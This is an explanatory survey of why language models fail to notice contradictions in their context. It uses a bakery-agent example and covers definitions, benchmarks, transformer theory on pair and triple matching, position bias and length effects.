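# Why language models fail to notice contradictions within their own context

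## What it means to miss a contradiction, and how this is measured

A large language model is a program that writes text piece by piece, choosing each piece based on all the text so far. That text, called the model's context, often contains statements that cannot all be true. Documents go out of date, sources disagree, people change their plans without saying so, and the context may include mistakes from the model's own earlier output. Language models frequently answer as if only one of the conflicting statements were there. Researchers have studied this failure under several names, including knowledge conflict, self-contradiction and conflict blindness.

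Suppose a model manages a bakery's stock, and in January it saves the note "Supplier delivers on Tuesdays." In June it receives either an email with the line "deliveries are on Fridays" or a final invoice showing that the supplier closed in March. In both cases the January note is out of date, but the model may keep scheduling someone to unload a van on Tuesday morning.

### Tokens, layers and agents

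Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Context windows*, a documentation page from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defines the context window as all the text a model can refer to while generating a response, including the response itself. The window includes standing instructions, the conversation, documents, tool results and the model's written reasoning, but not training data, the far larger body of text the model learned from beforehand. Anthropic's newest models of late 2026 accept up to a million tokens, so the note and the email would easily fit together. However, a model may not use everything that fits, and the same page warns that accuracy and recall degrade as the token count grows.

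Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that dates from 2017. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers, which a stack of layers then updates one layer at a time. The list at a given position and layer is called a hidden state. Within each layer, an operation called attention brings information from earlier positions into the current one (*Where is the Mind?*, 2026), and a small network then processes each position separately. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, reports that attention mostly routes and combines information across positions, while the small networks transform it and often add facts learned in training. The model uses the last hidden state to compute a probability for every possible next token. It outputs one token, adds it to the context, and repeats the process.

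So when the model reaches the word "Fridays", attention can bring in what the model computed earlier at "Tuesdays", but it may not. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* points out that *n* tokens have *n*² pairwise relationships. Even if each token attends only to earlier ones, a full million-token context has about half a trillion pairs, and the pair linking "Fridays" to "Tuesdays" in the bakery example is one of them.

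Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, a practice known as chain of thought, and this reasoning becomes part of the context. A model that has written "the note gives Tuesday, the email gives Friday" has stated the contradiction in a sentence it can read back, which makes the rest of the task much easier.

The bakery's stock manager is an agent, which Anthropic defines as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". It reads, acts, reads the result and acts again, and the full record of a run is called its trajectory. Long runs outgrow even a large context, so developers give agents a memory store, where they save notes outside the context to read later. Developers also use compaction, which replaces the older part of the conversation with a summary. Both methods can leave one half of a contradiction outside the context. A summary may keep "Tuesdays" but drop the email,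 or the agent may not load the note that contains the other half.

### What counts as a contradiction

Two statements contradict each other when they cannot both be true of the same thing at the same time. *Self-Contradictory Hallucinations of LLMs* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2023) bases its method on the fact that at least one of two contradictory sentences must be wrong. A checker can therefore establish that there is an error without knowing which sentence is false or consulting an outside source. The absence of a contradiction does not establish that the statements are true. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) observes that a false statement may be internally coherent. If every document in the bakery gives Tuesday as the van's day, the context is consistent even if the van has never come on a Tuesday.

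The words "at the same time" matter because the January note was probably true in January. It conflicts with the email only because the agent uses it to describe June. Even then, the two are not strictly contradictory, since a supplier might deliver on both days. Statements in everyday language seldom contradict each other in the strict logical sense, so tests generally go by what an ordinary reader would take them to mean.

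Missing a contradiction differs from hallucination, although the boundary is disputed. If the agent answers "Thursday", that is clearly a hallucination, because nothing in its context supports the answer. "Tuesday" is harder to classify. *HalluLens* (2025), a hallucination benchmark, separates output that is inconsistent with the input from output that is inconsistent with the training data, but "Tuesday" agrees with one part of the input and conflicts with another. *Conflict Blindness* (Kurfalı and Östling) puts such cases in a separate category, in which part of the context supports the answer and the model ignores the incompatible evidence. These errors are much harder to catch by checking the source, because a person who checks "Tuesday" finds the note that supports it and has no reason to look further.

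Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, would combine both into one concept. They define a hallucination as an output that implies a claim that is false in some reference world. Specifying that world includes setting a conflict policy, a rule for which source takes precedence. If the newest message takes precedence, "Tuesday" is false and therefore a hallucination. But the bakery never wrote down such a policy, so neither "Tuesday" nor "Friday" is clearly wrong. The mistake is giving either answer without acknowledging the other, which is a reason to keep the separate category.

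The other neighbouring fault is a clash between the context and what the model learned in training. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) adopts a standard classification from an earlier survey, which lists three kinds of conflict: between context and memory, within memory, and between parts of the context. "Memory" here means the numbers fixed by training, not an agent's memory store. If the supplier were a famous chain whose Wednesday deliveries had been widely discussed online, the note would conflict with the model's training. A small local supplier avoids this problem because it doesn't appear in the training text. Test designers get the same effect by inventing names. Kurfalı and Östling, for example, ask for the capital of "Xaltruvia", a made-up place that no training text could describe.

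### Explicit and implicit conflicts

The Friday email creates an explicit conflict, which is visible when the two lines are read side by side. The invoice creates an implicit conflict, which a reader can detect only by making one or more inferences. The invoice need not mention delivery days, because a supplier that closed in March makes no deliveries in June, on Tuesdays or any other day.

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for assistants with long memories, formally defines an implicit conflict by two conditions. First, an earlier message supports a belief, and a later message, together with world knowledge, entails that the belief no longer holds. Second, no later message openly negates, corrects or retires the old belief. Because the first condition includes world knowledge, noticing a conflict can depend on what the model learned in training, such as the fact that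 closed firms do not deliver, even when the conflict is wholly within the context.

Chao and colleagues further divide implicit conflicts into two kinds. In the first, both messages concern the same attribute, as when a user who lives in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In the second, a change in one attribute invalidates a belief about another, as with the bakery's invoice, where the change in the supplier's trading status means the delivery day no longer holds. They consider the second kind harder because no message states the link between the two attributes.

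*Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead counts a conflict as explicit if it takes at most one inferential step and as implicit if it takes at least two. A one-step conflict can therefore be explicit in one benchmark and implicit in another, so a score on "implicit conflicts" means little unless the reader knows how the benchmark defines them.

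### Four stages at which noticing can fail

To handle the email well, an agent has to find both statements, notice that they contradict each other, say so, and act on the contradiction. Failing at any of these stages can lead to the same result, with the person in the loading bay on Tuesday.

Finding means that both lines are in the context and the model draws on both. Registering means that something in the model's computation differs because the lines conflict. This stage has no outward sign of its own, so researchers look for it with a probe, a simple classifier trained on hidden states to separate conflicting inputs from consistent ones. Yang and colleagues report finding this internal difference even in models whose answers handle conflicts badly. Saying so means that the output mentions the conflict. When it doesn't, the usual result is silent resolution, in which the answer follows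 one statement and does not mention the other. Acting means that the roster changes, or that the agent calls the supplier before anyone writes one.

Success at a later stage does not prove success at the earlier ones. A model that habitually relies on the latest statement will answer "Friday" and plan for Friday without detecting any conflict, and it will answer wrongly when the latest statement is the mistaken one. A model can also report a conflict without locating it. In *Resolving Knowledge Conflicts in Large Language Models* (2023), models did well at judging whether a conflict was present but poorly at pinpointing the conflicting passages. *Towards Proactive Detection of User-Side Implicit Conflicts in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026) describes a model that sometimes gave the correct grounds for a conflict but still chose the wrong label.

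The questions in *STALE* test some of these abilities separately. In the bakery example, "Does the supplier still deliver on Tuesdays?" would test whether the model recognises that the old belief no longer holds. "Since the supplier comes on Tuesdays, who should unload?" would test whether it resists a false premise. "Plan next week's baking", which mentions neither the note nor the invoice, would test whether the model uses the new fact in its plan. Chao and colleagues found that systems often retrieved the updated evidence but failed to act on it.

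Records of real runs are a coarser measure. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) sorts evidence that an agent was wrong into four groups: used, acknowledged but not acted on, present in an agent's input but never mentioned, and never seen by any agent. Acknowledged evidence that wasn't acted on points to a failure at the last stage, and unseen evidence to a failure at the first. Unmentioned evidence is ambiguous because the model may have overlooked it, read it without noticing the contradiction, or noticed the contradiction and not reported it.

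Missed contradictions matter for safety because a long-running agent acts on its own notes, often without a person reading them. Wang and colleagues describe how a false assumption persists in memory, another agent reuses it, and an action based on it changes an outside system in a way that restoring a checkpoint cannot undo. They used a language model to annotate 95 failed runs. In 72% of them, the trajectory contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. The bakery example is also realistic. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier simulation of a vending business in which every model tested had runs that went off course because it misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or got caught in repeated loops. A missed delivery does little harm, but the same mechanism applies when an agent's outdated note concerns a patient's medication or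 a permission that somebody has since withdrawn.

### Prompted and unprompted detection

In a test of prompted detection, the researcher tells the model to look for contradictions. In a simple version, Mündler and colleagues show the model two statements, ask it to explain whether they contradict each other, and then ask for a yes or a no. The model doesn't have to search for the statements. In harder versions, the researcher gives the model a long document and asks whether it contradicts itself anywhere.

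In a test of unprompted detection, the model gets an ordinary task and has to point out the contradiction without being asked to look for one. *Who's Who* (2024) supplies passages that give different answers to a question, then asks the question with no hint that the passages disagree. This is much closer to the bakery example, where nobody tells the agent to check its notes before it writes the roster.

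The two kinds of test can give very different results for the same model. In *Silent Arbitration*, Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) gave five small and mid-sized models two opposing roles with equal authority. The models mentioned the conflict in 96% of answers when asked whether the roles were compatible, but in only half of their answers to ordinary tasks. The study used conflicting instructions, and models may handle conflicting facts differently. Some questions fall between the two kinds of test. "Does the supplier still deliver on Tuesdays?" doesn't mention a contradiction, but "still" suggests fairly clearly that the delivery day may have changed.

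### The measures

The detection rate, or recall, is the share of real contradictions that a model reports. A model that flags everything scores 100%, so recall should be reported with the false-alarm rate, which is the share of consistent texts that the model wrongly flags. Instead of the false-alarm rate, many papers report precision, the share of flags that are correct, or F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

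Precision and F1 depend heavily on how common contradictions are in the test set. A model that flags 80% of conflicting statements and 20% of harmless ones has a precision of 80% and an F1 of 0.80 on a test set split evenly between the two. Kurfalı and Östling cite an estimate that about 3.3% of the facts in English Wikipedia contradict something else in it. Among 1,000 facts at that rate, the same model would catch about 26 of the 33 real conflicts and raise about 193 false alarms. With seven false alarms for each correct warning, a user would soon switch the warnings off. Precision in this case is only 12%, and F1 is about 0.21.

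Accuracy, the share of answers that match a reference answer, can be measured only if someone has decided which statement the model should choose. Yang and colleagues use it when one conclusion is correct, but when several views are legitimate, they measure how evenly a summary draws on them. Accuracy also gives full credit to the model that answers "Friday" by default. Kurfalı and Östling need no reference answer because they plant three incompatible invented facts and record whether the answer gives one of them, presents several as plausible, or declines to choose. Lee and colleagues grade disclosure more finely, separating answers that state an incompatibility, answers that only mention a tension, and answers that mention neither.

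Locating the evidence is the strictest of these measures, because the model has to point to the two passages that contradict each other and gets no credit for a lucky "yes". It is also the measure closest to what the bakery needs. Someone who has to decide by Monday whether to expect a van gets little help from being told only that the records contain an inconsistency.

Free-text answers need a grader, which is now often another language model. Chao and colleagues checked theirs against human judgement and found 95.8% agreement. Lee and colleagues compared five candidate judges on 120 responses before choosing one, but still warn that subtle compromises may reflect the judge's own assumptions.

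## Theory: what the transformer architecture makes easy and hard to notice

A context of 2,000 statements contains 1,999,000 pairs, and any of them might be an explicit conflict, so ruling out such conflicts means comparing every pair. This would still miss some contradictions, because three or more statements can contradict each other as a group even when every pair is consistent. The same context contains about 1.33 billion triples.

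Three statements can contradict each other as a group even when any two of them are consistent. An example is "Anna is in Oslo or Bergen", "Anna is not in Oslo" and "Anna is not in Bergen". The first and second put her in Bergen, the first and third put her in Oslo, and the second and third allow her to be in Trondheim, but no city fits all three. The same can happen with any number of statements from three up. If one statement says Anna is in one of ten cities and ten others each rule out a different one of those cities, the eleven statements can't all be true, but any ten of them can.

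### Pairs and triples

For every token, an attention head computes a query, a key and a value, each a list of numbers. *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (Serret, Cortinovis and colleagues, 2026) sets out the arithmetic. The head scores each token it may read by multiplying the current token's query by that token's key, so each score depends on only two tokens. It then converts the scores into weights that add up to 1 and outputs the weighted average of the values. Each layer runs several heads in parallel.

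Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2023), in *Representational Strengths and Limitations of Transformers*, built two test problems around this fact. The input is a list *X* of *N* whole numbers, and the model must mark each number that belongs to a match:

- Match2(*X*)ᵢ = 1 if there is a *j* such that *x*ᵢ + *x*ⱼ = 0 (mod *M*), and 0 otherwise
- Match3(*X*)ᵢ = 1 if there are *j* and *k* such that *x*ᵢ + *x*ⱼ + *x*ₖ = 0 (mod *M*), and 0 otherwise

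The condition "= 0 (mod *M*)" means that the sum is a multiple of *M*. With *M* = 10 and the list 1, 2, 7, no two numbers add up to a multiple of 10, but all three together do, so Match2 is 0 everywhere and Match3 is 1 everywhere. Similarly, any two of the statements about Anna are consistent, but together they contradict each other.

One attention head with three-dimensional queries and keys solves Match2 for a list of any length. The construction places each number on a circle so that the score for two numbers is proportional to cos(2π(*x*ᵢ + *x*ⱼ)/*M*), which peaks only when they match, meaning their sum is a multiple of *M*. After scaling, almost all the attention weight falls on matching numbers and on a blank token at the end of the list, which receives the weight when nothing matches. Each number in the list has a value of 1, and the blank has a value of 0. The head's output is therefore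 at least 1/3 if there is a match and at most 1/6 if there is none, and the small network that follows converts this into a yes or a no.

Match3 requires a far larger layer. Let *H* be the number of heads in a layer, *m* the length of its queries and keys, and *p* the number of bits of precision. Sanford and colleagues prove that a single layer cannot solve Match3 if *mpH* ≤ *cN*/log log *N*, where *N* is the length of the input and *c* is a constant. The size of the layer must therefore grow almost in proportion to *N*.

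In the proof, two people, Alice and Bob, each hold half of the list. The numbers are chosen so that the answer at the first position reveals whether two sets, one known to Alice and one to Bob, have a member in common. To find this out, Alice and Bob must exchange at least as many bits as there are possible members. But an attention layer combines the two halves only through a few weighted sums, so they could simulate a small layer by exchanging only a few bits. If such a layer solved Match3, they could find the answer with fewer bits than the minimum, which is impossible. *Strassen Attention, Split VC Dimension and Compositionality in Transformers* (2025) proves a similar limit for one layer by a different method. Sanford and colleagues also show that a modified attention that scores three tokens at once solves Match3 in a single layer.

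### What more layers add

Real models have dozens of layers, and some triples become easy to find with just two. If two members of each triple are always adjacent, the first layer can add neighbouring numbers and the second can run the Match2 construction on the sums. If all three members lie within a short window, one layer is enough, although its queries and keys must grow with the width of the window.

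For unrestricted triples, Sanford and colleagues only conjecture that many layers do not help much. They expect that any transformer that solves Match3 must have a width, depth or precision that grows as some power of *N*, and they support this with an informal argument about how many inputs each position can take into account. They do prove that a transformer can solve the problem by brute force, with each layer testing a batch of pairs against the whole list until the layers have covered every pair. With *m* = 128, the figure they give for GPT-3, a layer with one head would test 63 pairs, so 2,000 numbers would take nearly 32,000 layers. Nobody has ruled out a better design that needs far fewer.

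Proofs do exist for related tasks, some of which are closer to real contradictions. Suppose the bakery's records show that its rye flour comes from Hansen's, that Hansen's closed in March, and that a van will bring rye flour on Tuesday. To notice the problem, a model must look up the supplier of the rye flour and then that supplier's status. Mathematicians call this composing two functions. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) proves that one attention layer cannot do it reliably when there are too many possible entries for the layer's size. The second look-up is the obstacle because all the heads in a layer read at once, before "Hansen's" is available to search with.

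A second layer can use the first layer's output, but longer chains of look-ups raise the same difficulty again. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) gives the first unconditional lower bounds on function composition for multi-layer models that read from left to right, but the task in its multi-layer proofs is more complicated than a plain chain of look-ups. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) presents evidence that plain chains also need more layers as they get longer, but it proves this only under restrictions on how attention behaves and describes the unrestricted case as apparently open.

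Two further results concern contradictions that run in a loop. "The audit came before the sale, the sale before the fire, and the fire before the audit" is a cycle, and *Understanding Transformer Reasoning Capabilities via Graph Algorithms* (2024) proves that a single layer can detect cycles only if its width grows nearly in proportion to the length of the input. The second kind of loop arises if, in a yes-or-no vote, Anna voted like Ben, Ben voted like Carl, and Carl voted differently from Anna. These statements can't all be true, because such a loop is consistent only when it contains an even number of "differently" statements. Testing whether a count is odd or even is the parity problem, and *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026) proves that one layer with *k* heads can solve it for *k* items but not *k* + 1, even with unlimited precision.

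Depth makes the vote loop much easier to check. According to Sanford and colleagues, Bingbin Liu and colleagues proved in 2022 that transformers with about log *N* layers can carry out any computation that reads a sequence in order and remembers only which of a few states it is in. Parity needs two states, odd and even, so a loop of 2,000 statements listed in order would take something like eleven layers, give or take a constant factor, and current models have more than that. The one-layer theorems therefore explain why depth is needed, but they do not predict that a deep model will miss the contradiction.

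### How far a matching task stands for contradiction

A single formula defines which numbers match, but whether two sentences conflict depends on what their words mean. "Deliveries are on Fridays" conflicts with "Supplier delivers on Tuesdays" and just as much with "The van comes the day after Monday". Before attention can find such a pair, earlier layers must gather each statement's meaning from several tokens and produce queries and keys that give clashing statements a high score. The Match2 theorem proves that suitable weights exist for numbers, but it doesn't establish whether training finds comparable weights for language, and training to predict the next word may do little to encourage them.

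The results about triples, however, probably overstate the difficulty, because a model fails Match3 if it gets even one possible list wrong. Sanford and colleagues suggest that Match2 resembles a basic operation in language, such as linking two mentions of the same person, and they doubt that language modelling needs Match3 at all. Most triples in real text come with clues. All three statements about Anna mention her by name, so a model can collect them and ignore the other billion triples. Collecting statements does take capacity. Sanford and colleagues also prove that a single head can average *q* freely chosen items only if its queries and keys grow roughly in proportion to *q*, but this is a modest requirement when *q* is three.

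The architecture is therefore a poor explanation for why a model would miss the conflict between the Tuesday note and the Friday email. The conflict involves only two statements, and attention is best at comparing pairs. When a model misses a conflict like this, the cause is more likely what it learned to compare, where the statements appear in the context, or what it does with the result of the comparison.

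### Consistency in general, and what written reasoning adds

Some contradictions are hard to find by any known method. Deciding whether a set of statements built from "and", "or" and "not" can all be true is called the satisfiability problem. Stephen Cook proved in 1971 that it is NP-complete, and nobody knows a fast general method for any NP-complete problem. Fifty yes-or-no facts allow more than a quadrillion combinations, and in the worst case the time every known method takes grows exponentially with the number of facts.

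How hard it is to find a contradiction depends on the form of the statements. If each offers at most two alternatives, like "Oslo or Bergen", a program can quickly check even thousands of them together by following the implications. If statements can offer three alternatives, the problem is as hard as the general one. We therefore shouldn't expect a language model, a person or a logic program to catch every implicit conflict. But the conflicts that cause trouble at the bakery take only two or three steps to find, far too few for this kind of difficulty to arise.

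A transformer has a tighter limit because it puts each token through a fixed number of layers. Writing out its reasoning loosens this limit, because each new token gets a fresh pass through all the layers and can build on earlier conclusions. When a model writes "Anna is not in Oslo, so she must be in Bergen", it reduces a contradiction among three statements to one between two, since the new sentence directly conflicts with "she is not in Bergen". In the Hansen's example, the model can likewise write down the supplier's name and then use it in the next look-up.

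Sanford and colleagues cite a more general theorem, which Colin Wei and colleagues published in 2022. A transformer with about log *T* layers can approximate any computer program that runs for *T* steps, provided that the transformer also writes for *T* steps. In principle, then, a model that writes for long enough can run any consistency check that a computer can. Whether it does so depends on what it writes about. It could draw an intermediate conclusion from any of 1,999,000 pairs, and a model that reasons only about the user's question will skip nearly all of them.

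### A later statement cannot change an earlier one

Match2 marks both members of a matching pair, but a language model that reads from left to right can mark only the later one, because a causal mask prevents each token from drawing on later tokens. The hidden states at "Tuesdays" in the January note depend only on the text up to that word, so they would be the same if the Friday email had never arrived. This allows a chatbot to store the keys and values of earlier tokens instead of recomputing them as the conversation grows, as Serret and colleagues explain.

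The model can therefore compare the two lines only at "Fridays" or later, for example when it reads a question about deliveries or writes its answer. If it doesn't compare them while reading the email, it has no earlier comparison to use when it reaches the question. "When does the supplier deliver?" fits both lines equally well, and each attention head returns a weighted average of the information it attends to. If nine-tenths of the weight goes to the January note, the email contributes only a tenth. The note's hidden states don't mark it as out of date, because the model computed them before it read the email.

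*Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) shows that a model can retrieve information less accurately when it reads the information before the question. Models were given a list of random keys, each paired with a random value, and asked for the value of one key. With 300 pairs and the question at the end, the accuracy of GPT-3.5-Turbo (16K) fell as low as 45.6%, depending on where the pair was in the list. When the question also appeared before the list, the model answered every item correctly, because it could recognise the right pair as it read. The same change made little difference when the task was to answer questions from documents. In unprompted detection, the model has no early question to help it, since it reads the note in January without knowing that delivery days will matter in June.

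### Lost in the middle

The main experiment by Liu and colleagues became the standard reference on position bias. They took 2,655 real Google queries whose answers appear in Wikipedia. For each query they assembled 10, 20 or 30 short passages, of which only one contained the answer. The others were passages that a search system had ranked as most relevant but that lacked the answer. Moving the answer passage up or down the list changed nothing about the task except position. The accuracies with 20 passages were:

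| Position of the answer | 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 75.8% | 57.2% | 53.8% | 55.4% | 63.2% |
| LongChat-13B (16K) | 68.6% | 57.4% | 55.3% | 52.5% | 55.0% |
| Claude-1.3 | 59.9% | 55.9% | 56.8% | 57.2% | 60.1% |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 53.7% | 51.8% | 52.2% | 52.7% | 56.3% |

GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 56.1% of the questions correctly without any passages, and did slightly worse when given passages with the answer in the tenth. Its accuracy followed a clear U shape, high when the answer was near the beginning or end and low when it was in the middle, but the pattern already varied between models. Claude-1.3's accuracy was nearly flat, and the smallest Llama-2 model, with 7 billion parameters, did better only when the answer was near the end.

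These are models from 2023, and later results are mixed. *HELMET* (2024), which tested contexts of up to 128,000 tokens, found that models generally favored text near the end of the input, and that in long inputs they often did better with facts in the middle than at the start. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) attributes poor use of the middle of the context to training that didn't teach models that crucial information can appear anywhere. It reports that training a 7-billion-parameter model on questions about short segments scattered through long texts largely overcame the problem.

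Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026), in *Not All Needles Are Found*, tested four commercial models from 2025. They planted invented facts at ten depths in texts adapted from Balzac's novels, at ten lengths up to each model's maximum, and asked 30 questions about each text. Gemini-2.5-flash and DeepSeek-v3.2-chat extracted facts almost perfectly at every depth, with overall accuracies of 98.4% and 99.4%. ChatGPT-5-mini dropped to about 80% when the facts were halfway through the text. Claude-4.5-haiku had the most pronounced U-shaped accuracy curve, and its accuracy on questions that required an inference fell to nearly 50% in the middle. All four models are older than the strongest models of late 2026, and several are small, but the Gemini and DeepSeek results show that a model need not be worse at retrieving facts from the middle of a long context.

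Contradictory statements are often far apart, which makes them harder to notice. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili also scattered ten facts across contexts of maximum length. When the facts clustered around the middle and the prompt warned against making things up, ChatGPT-5-mini extracted none of them. Claude-4.5-haiku scored no more than 20% on inferences even when most of the facts were near the two ends. A model that can find one statement may therefore still fail to find two and reason from both. Position can also influence which of two conflicting statements a model follows, but that is a separate question from whether it notices the conflict.

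### Where the U-shape comes from

The causal mask favours the start of the context because the first token can influence the last one both directly and through every token in between that attends to it. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* that this advantage grows with every layer of a simplified transformer made only of attention, until the first token has practically all the influence. Positional encodings, which represent the distance between tokens, often counteract this by favouring nearby text.

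Real models do not collapse onto their first token. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to residual connections, which add each layer's output to its input instead of replacing the input. A token's own information can therefore pass from layer to layer unchanged, which favours the last token, where the model makes its prediction.

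A context of four tokens is enough to see both effects. Suppose each token spreads its attention evenly over itself and everything before it, and suppose a residual connection keeps half of each token's old content. The shares of influence on the last token are then:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, attention only | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Two layers, attention only | 52% | 27% | 15% | 6% |
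| Two layers with residual connections | 26% | 19% | 16% | 39% |

The second layer shifts influence towards the start of the context, and the residual connections restore influence at the end. Even before any training, influence is therefore U-shaped across positions, and lowest in the middle.

Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, did the same calculation for long contexts and deep models, then checked it on real architectures. He gave a 24-layer Qwen2 model random weights and measured how strongly a small change at each of 2,048 positions affected the final hidden state. The influence formed a pronounced U across positions, and removing the positional encoding left this shape almost unchanged. A trained copy kept the broad U but added sharp spikes at the boundaries between documents, so training had made it sensitive to changes in the text. Herasimchyk and colleagues tested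 their theory on trained models. Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, its predictions differed from the measured influence by an average of 0.09, compared with 0.62 for the attention-only theory.

However, a position with little influence on average can still supply the answer when the question calls for it, so low influence need not mean low accuracy. Chowdhury says that his measure does not directly capture retrieval and that the bias can be overcome. Wu and colleagues measured retrieval in small networks trained on artificial data. They saw the U only when the training examples favoured the first and last positions, and not when answers were spread evenly. This supports the view that training data matters as much as architecture.

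*An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers* (Huan and Yuan, July 2026) challenged the stronger readings of this work. Huan and Yuan argue that neither the causal mask nor the residual connections force a U-shape on their own. The mask can amplify the influence of early positions, depending on the weights and the data. If the model's output already favors the end of the context, residual connections can preserve that preference, but they do not create it. The paper lists conditions that guarantee both ends more influence than the middle, but a trained model does not necessarily meet them.

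This is compatible with Chowdhury's result, because random weights and evenly spread attention are a special case. The two papers disagree about what survives training, and the retrieval results favour Huan and Yuan because Gemini-2.5-flash and DeepSeek-v3.2-chat, which are also transformers, had nearly flat accuracy. The U-shape is best understood as a tendency that models start with and that training can strengthen, hide or largely remove.

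### Length alone

A model may find both statements and still reason badly from them. Du, Tian and colleagues tested this in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) by splitting ordinary problems into evidence and a question and putting filler text between them. In a separate test, they checked whether the model could recite the evidence and the question with every token correct. With 30,000 tokens of context, Llama-3.1-8B did so for 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems, but its accuracy in answering those problems was 24.2% lower than without the filler.

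Distraction by the filler explains at most part of the loss in accuracy. Du and colleagues replaced the filler with blank spaces, and accuracy still fell. They then masked it, so that the model could attend only to the evidence and the question, and only the distance between them changed. With 30,000 masked tokens, Llama's accuracy at summing three numbers from a list of 50 fell from 97% to 47%. Accuracy also dropped by up to 20 points when the evidence was right next to the question, with the blanks in front of both. They connect the losses to training, in which some positions appear much more often than others.

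The larger commercial models they tested held up better. With 30,000 blank tokens, GPT-4o still added the three numbers correctly every time but lost 7 points on school mathematics problems, while Gemini 2.0 improved by about 6 points on the same problems. None of these models is current, and Du and colleagues did not test contradictions. But noticing an implicit conflict requires the kind of small inference that got worse in these tests, and one of their examples is a missed contradiction. The problem stated that *x*1 is 100 and that *x*2 equals *x*1. The question, 25,000 blank tokens later, was to find *x*3, which is *x*2 plus 46. The model wrote that *x*2 equals 100, but three lines later it wrote that it did not have the value of *x*2 and concluded that the problem could not be solved.

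## Tests in which the model is told to look for contradictions

To measure how well a model finds contradictions on request, a researcher needs documents whose contradictions are already known. Few real documents have had their contradictions catalogued, so most test designers take a consistent document, plant one contradiction in it, and ask the model whether the document contradicts itself and where. They also ask about unaltered documents, to count false alarms. Because the model is told what to look for, its score is roughly an upper limit on what it would notice unasked.

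### A planted contradiction

*ContraDoc* (Li, Raheja and Kumar, 2024) is a test of this kind that other researchers were still using in 2026. Its documents are news articles, stories and Wikipedia articles of 100 to 2,200 tokens. GPT-4 picked out statements in them and wrote a contradictory version of each. A program then either added this version to the document or replaced the original statement with it, keeping only edits that left the text fluent. Two people checked each remaining edit. The finished set has 449 contradictory documents and 442 consistent ones.

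*Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) reprints one item, a three-sentence description of a novel. The first sentence describes the book as "the result of a promise to a dying man". The second says that its hero, William Porphyry Benham, devoted his life to the idea of living nobly and thoroughly. The third, which was planted, describes the book as "the result of a bet between two friends". The correct verdict is that the document contradicts itself.

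Li and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 on three tasks of increasing difficulty. In the first, the model answers yes or no to whether a document contradicts itself. In the second, it is told that the document contains a contradiction and lists the five most suspicious sentences. In the third, it must give a verdict and support it with evidence. GPT-4 did best and could outperform the human participants, but it was still unreliable. The models were much better at finding contradictions about facts than about feelings or opinions, such as a rescue team that searches for a boy worriedly in one sentence and happily in another.

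If a test checks only whether the returned evidence includes the right sentence, a system can pass by returning every sentence in the document. In *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore also measure what share of the returned sentences is correct.

### A newer model on the same documents

Liu and colleagues gave all 891 documents to GPT-6 Sol, a general-purpose OpenAI model of 2026. It missed 31% of the contradictory documents and wrongly flagged 13% of the consistent ones. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on the two groups, was 77.7%, compared with 50% for guessing. Its detection rate varied greatly with the kind of contradiction:

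| Planted contradiction | Detected by GPT-6 Sol |
|---|---|
| New sentence inserted, original kept | 93% |
| New sentence replaced the original | 53% |
| Negation or number | 90% |
| Content or fact | 71% |
| Opinion or emotion | 40% |

The first two rows roughly match the distinction between explicit and implicit conflicts. After an insertion, the document contains both the original statement and its opposite, like the bakery's Tuesday note and Friday email. After a replacement, the original statement is gone, and the new one conflicts only with what the rest of the document states or implies, which is more like the invoice from the closed supplier. The two groups may also differ in subject matter, so the comparison isn't clean, but a gap of 40 points is large.

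GPT-6 Sol might do better under other conditions. Liu and colleagues asked for a verdict and a probability with no explanation. On the benchmark's logical tasks, the model took about two seconds per answer, which leaves little time for reasoning. Because it didn't cite evidence sentences, some of its correct verdicts may also be based on the wrong passage.

### Finding the statements among similar ones

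Many systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system searches for documents and a language model answers from them. *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems* (Gokul, Tenneti and Nakkiran, 2025) tested whether models could find contradictions in such documents. The models detected 0.6% to 45.6% of the contradictions inside a single document, depending on the model and the prompt. For contradictions between two documents, the best result was 89.3%. These may be easier to detect because each document gives a consistent account that can be compared with the other, while a document that contradicts itself doesn't separate the conflicting accounts.

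*Logic Haystacks* (Sileo, 2025) presents a test that defines contradictions unambiguously. A program generates simple English sentences, each paired with a logical formula. A theorem prover checks that the sentences are consistent with each other, that an added statement contradicts them, and that every sentence in the answer is necessary for the contradiction. In a small example, the sentences are "Everyone who is happy is rich", "Mary is happy" and "Nina is rich". The added statement is "Mary is not rich", and the correct answer is the first two sentences.

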